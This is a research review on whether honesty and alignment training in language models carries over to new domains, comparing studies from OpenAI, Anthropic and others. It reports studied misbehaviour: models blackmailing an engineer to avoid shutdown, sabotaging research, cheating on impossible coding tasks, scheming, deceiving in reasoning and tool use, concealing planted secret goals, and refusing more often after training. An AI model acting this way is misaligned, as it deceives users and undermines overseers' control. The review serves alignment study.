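Expert grading is one substitute for automatic checking. Physicians can write rubrics for medical advice that no program could assess. But they don't agree on everything, and a person or model still has to judge whether each answer meets the rubric.

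Researchers can also give a model a secret. For example, they instruct a model acting as a tutor to get the student's email address without revealing that goal, then ask it whether it had a hidden goal. They know the true answer because they wrote the instruction. But the model also has that instruction in its context, whereas a model that has written a weak literature review may not have detected the weakness.

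Finally, testers can use questions with known answers but keep those answers out of training, as Damani and colleagues did when they tested RLCR on new subjects. The model has then had no more practice being graded on those subjects than on subjects nobody can check. Still, questions with known answers tend to be short and settled, and the model may have seen similar ones at an earlier stage of training.

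A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what it believed, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

Bad behaviour can spread from one area to another. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may start to deceive people or give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way.

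The study covers fifteen traits and twelve domains, from medicine and law to games and creative writing. One trait is truthfulness, defined as staying with the strongest claim the evidence supports. Another is metacognitive transparency, or making assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections visible. Others, such as fairness and protecting the weaker party in a conflict, have less to do with honesty. For a given trait and domain, a language model wrote a realistic conversation meant to require more than ordinary helpfulness. In a scientific conversation, for example, the responding model might have to separate measured results from assumed ones. Each conversation came with criteria describing a good response and the failures to avoid.

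The team then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other model, the team replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations.

On fresh conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 for the baseline to 0.61, and the truthfulness score rose from 0.37 to 0.54. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. The tests it improved on include DeceptionBench and MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

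Sixteen of the tests drew on real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. Misbehaviour may be rarer in ordinary conversations, which would leave less room to improve. Even so, the headline figure probably overstates the difference a typical user would notice.

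### Training on health alone, or without it

Since the conversations covered twelve domains, some of the gains might have come from overlap between training and tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model, using only health conversations for the 5%, and tested it on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The table gives four of the results. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

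| Test | Baseline | Trained on health |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |

The difference on general misalignment could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Health conversations have little in common with impossible coding tasks, so the model can't have learned to handle the coding tasks from similar examples.

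In another run, the team left out all health and science conversations. The resulting model still improved on tests of health and mental health, including some with rubrics written by physicians.

In the most informative run, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same 5% of data but scored its answers for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits was significantly better on seven. Training on conversations about difficult situations therefore wasn't enough to improve behaviour, because the improvement depended on how the answers were scored.

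### How far the gains depend on judges and refusals

These rewards could not have come from anything like an answer key. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the criteria but don't say who or what applied them. Reinforcement learning requires grading so many responses that it was almost certainly a language model, so this is a study of training with judges and doesn't show that honesty carries over from work that a program has checked.

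If language models also graded the tests, some of the improvement may come from writing answers that such judges rate highly. Liu and colleagues' deceptive model also fooled a judge it hadn't trained with, so results from a different test with a different judge aren't necessarily independent evidence.

Several results are hard to explain this way. The trained model solved 30.5% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, and a judge's taste has no obvious bearing on whether code works. The results on honesty in coding are less consistent. The health-trained model cheated much less on impossible tasks, but in a separate analysis of such tasks, the model trained on all twelve domains and the baseline both misbehaved between 47% and 50% of the time. Given the gain in coding skill, the trained model may also have done better on some alignment tests because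 it had become more capable.

The trained model also refused more requests than the baseline did, 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals don't explain the gains, because the trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only the questions both models answered. The average gain was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

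However, seven of those 20 tests measure the traits used in training. The average gain was 0.20 on those seven and only 0.06 on the other 13. On tests of deception and scheming, it was often close to zero:

| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained | Score when both answered, baseline | Score when both answered, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |
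| Deception about images and other media | 8.3% | 15.9% | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |

On the first three tests, any overall improvement must have come almost entirely from questions that at least one model refused. Refusing can be the right response to a request to deceive someone. But knowing that the model refuses more often does little to help a user decide whether to believe its answers.

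The training made good behaviour harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt encouraging careful advice raised both models' scores by similar amounts, so the trained model hadn't stopped responding to instructions in general.

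### Advice about ethical dilemmas

Anthropic's research on transfer is mostly about harmful actions, but it directly compares training that carried over with training that didn't. In 2025 the company found that models in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it as the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of staged dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

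The researchers first trained the AI on dilemmas much like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 examples and used a judge to keep those in which the AI behaved well. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its values, and finally conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
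| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on advice conversations, in which the model never faced a dilemma itself, achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. More importantly, training on advice produced the best overall score in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there. A developer who had looked only at results on the staged dilemmas would have considered the two methods equally good.

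Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases that resemble its tests can make problems harder to detect without making them much rarer. The same could happen with honesty. If a developer trained a model on failed coding sessions like those in Anthropic's summary test, its score on that test would rise even if it became no more candid about other work.

The effect of training on ethical advice depends on the standard applied to the answers as well as on the subject. To produce the data, Claude drafted an answer to each user, then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. The rate of misbehaviour was 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it. OpenAI's comparison of rewards suggests the same, since in both cases the conversations had little effect until the developers applied a more demanding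 standard to the answers.

Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the advantage of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was itself aimed at preventing harm. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, so the results don't show whether honesty would survive long training against a checker the model can exploit.

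### Reasons to expect narrow transfer

In December 2026, seven months after that study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from inside the company, not a measurement, but it comes from a team that investigates Claude's misbehaviour. The success of the advice data is compatible with this judgment, because that dataset was the best of many that Kutasov and colleagues tried. Most of the others would have made transfer look much weaker.

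In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied some of the model's good behaviour to a context as narrow as the name. Similarly, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer can't assume that a model describing Claude's honesty is also describing its own.

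OpenAI's figures also suggest that no single trait of honesty accounts for most behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues ranked 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.11, and it fell to 0.06 after they adjusted for general ability. Both averages are higher than chance would produce, which the researchers take as a sign that the tests share some underlying cause. But with correlations this low, a model's rank on one test is usually a poor guide to its rank on another. Even two tests of reward hacking did not agree strongly.

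How honesty training carries over to other areas can depend on what a model learned beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, a developer's description of intended behaviour, before training them on examples of good behaviour. Models that saw identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specs. One model may therefore learn a general principle from a set of honest answers while another learns something different.

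*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that training methods chosen for their benchmark scores can transfer beyond those benchmarks. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods and data that would reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, without much loss of ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

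This seems to conflict with Anthropic's failed attempt to train on test-like dilemmas, but the agents were free to propose any data, and they optimised several benchmarks at once. A method that raises several scores is less likely to rely on a peculiarity of one test. Even so, the project covers failures that existing benchmarks can measure, so it doesn't show what happens with dishonesty that no benchmark detects.

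### Training models to admit mistakes

Developers can also train a model to admit when it has lied. In self-report fine-tuning, the model imitates short conversations in which it answers a factual question and the user then asks whether the answer was a lie. Half of the answers are wrong, and the model confesses to those and confirms that it told the truth in the rest. Earlier work found that models trained this way also revealed hidden goals, which the training did not cover.

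The method trains models to confess wrong answers, but also to give them. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to fix this by using mistakes the model already makes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question from a multiple-choice benchmark ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They then used the same 594 questions to train two versions of the model, one to confess to wrong answers that the researchers supplied and GPT-4.1 had never chosen, and the other to confess to GPT-4.1's own wrong answers.

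The first test of transfer put a right or wrong answer in the model's mouth, told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The score is

(confessions when the answer was wrong) − (confessions when it was right)

in percentage points, so a model that always confessed would score 0. The version trained on supplied errors scored 48. The version trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the untrained model. With no special instructions, all three confessed readily. An instruction to defend the answer was enough to stop the untrained model from confessing reliably, but the two trained versions differed clearly only when the instructions also told them to conceal mistakes.

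In the second test, the model acted as a tutor whose secret goal was either to get the user's email address or to get the user to visit a link. The version trained on supplied errors almost always admitted the goal when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably revealed the goal when asked open-ended questions. The other version did much worse.

Training on supplied errors still made GPT-4.1 less accurate. On factual questions the model had previously answered correctly, that version was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own errors and 9% for the untrained model. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the version trained on supplied errors, though more effective, is suitable only for auditing, where developers want to uncover hidden behaviour and don't intend to release the model.

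A natural explanation is that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes. If so, training it to call them lies would teach it to say something it had no grounds to believe, which isn't honesty. The researchers tested this by comparing mistakes the model made in about 13% of its attempts with mistakes it made in about 65%. The versions trained on each kind were equally poor at admitting hidden goals, so the strength of the belief seems to matter little. But the model never gives the supplied answers on its own, and the experiment can't rule out that 0% differs in some important way from 13%.

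Training on the model's own mistakes worked better in one respect. When asked whether one of its own wrong answers was correct, that version answered no 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the version trained on supplied errors. Recognizing its own errors is closer to what most users need from a model, since few are trying to uncover a secret goal. The evidence is weak, though, because the test contained only wrong answers, so a model that had learned to reject every answer would also have done well. All the experiments used GPT-4.1, and most versions were trained only once.

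### Whether skill carries over

Skill also affects how many false reports a user gets, since a model that does an unchecked task well has fewer failures to conceal. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), an early study from the University of North Carolina, trained open models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and trivia, and the researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade. Models trained on easy questions often did well on hard ones, and sometimes matched models trained on hard questions. The researchers point out that collecting easy questions can even be better, because labels for hard ones cost more and contain more mistakes.

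However, the hard questions in this study still have answer keys. College physics is harder than third-grade science, but answers to both are right or wrong in the same sense. The result therefore supports training on easy problems when experts struggle to label hard ones. It provides much less evidence about advice on a care home, where the experts may not agree on an answer.

Skill carried over less well between subjects in later work using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The accuracy of Damani and colleagues' models improved far more in the subject used for training than in others.

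### How much more training an unchecked task needs

In an online discussion, Pfau gave a rough estimate of how many more training examples a model needs when it relies on transfer. Suppose a model would reach some level of skill at an unchecked task after training on *n* examples of it, if somebody could grade them. It would need *kn* examples of a related task with a checker to reach the same level. Pfau's best guess is that *k* is between 3 and 10 for closely related tasks, such as when a model trains on more olympiad problems to get better at the looser task of comparing the clarity of two proofs.

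Even a multiplier of 10 might be practical. If an expert needs ten minutes to compare two proofs, 1,000 comparisons would take about 167 hours. A program could instead check answers to 10,000 olympiad problems against a key almost instantly, although the model would need more computing time to write those answers. But Pfau notes that the multiplier isn't constant, because returns diminish within a narrow subject. Once the model has learned all it can about clear writing from olympiad problems, more of them won't help.

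Pfau also distinguishes how strong transfer is in general from whether there is a special barrier between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. A multiplier of 5 between olympiad problems and judging clarity wouldn't establish such a barrier, because the multiplier between mathematics and chemistry might be just as large. To find a barrier, researchers would have to compare transfer to easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks that are equally unlike the training task. Pfau accepts that some areas need their own training, and that some of these may lack checkers.

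Progress on unchecked tasks is also easy to miss. METR's staff rejected all the tests that models had designed, but they could have done so whether the designs were hopeless or nearly good enough. Checking each design against a list of requirements for the task would show whether models were getting closer.

The estimate is about skill, and honesty may not carry over in the same way. Training on more olympiad problems should eventually make a model somewhat better at judging proofs. But if the reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance, more problems will give the model more practice at guessing, and it won't learn to be honest about what it doesn't know, however many are added.

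The table compares the main studies by what the researchers trained, how they scored it and what carried over.

| Study | Training | Source of the score or standard | Tested on | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Answers with stated confidence | Answer key | Other subjects with keys | Roughly half of RLVR's calibration error |
| Shi and colleagues | Refusing unanswerable mathematics | Labels on the problems | Unanswerable factual questions | Many more refusals, perhaps too many |
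| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Fifteen traits in twelve domains | Written criteria | 53 other tests | Better on 44, partly through refusals |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Good behaviour in health only | Written criteria | 19 tests outside health | Better on 17 |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice on ethical dilemmas | Claude's rewriting, guided by its constitution | Staged dilemmas and a broad audit | Better on both |
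| Kutasov and colleagues | Dilemmas like those in the test | Judge's selection of examples | Staged dilemmas and a broad audit | Better on the dilemmas only |
| Chen and colleagues | Methods chosen by AI agents | Public benchmarks | Unused benchmark, audits, larger models | Fewer of the targeted failures |
| Chaurasia and colleagues | Confessing supplied errors | Known right answers | Pressure to conceal, secret goals | Strong transfer, but 48% factual errors |
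| Chaurasia and colleagues | Confessing the model's own errors | Known right answers | Pressure to conceal, secret goals | Little transfer, 11% factual errors |
| *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* | Easy questions | Answer key | Hard questions with keys | Skill, sometimes as much as from hard questions |
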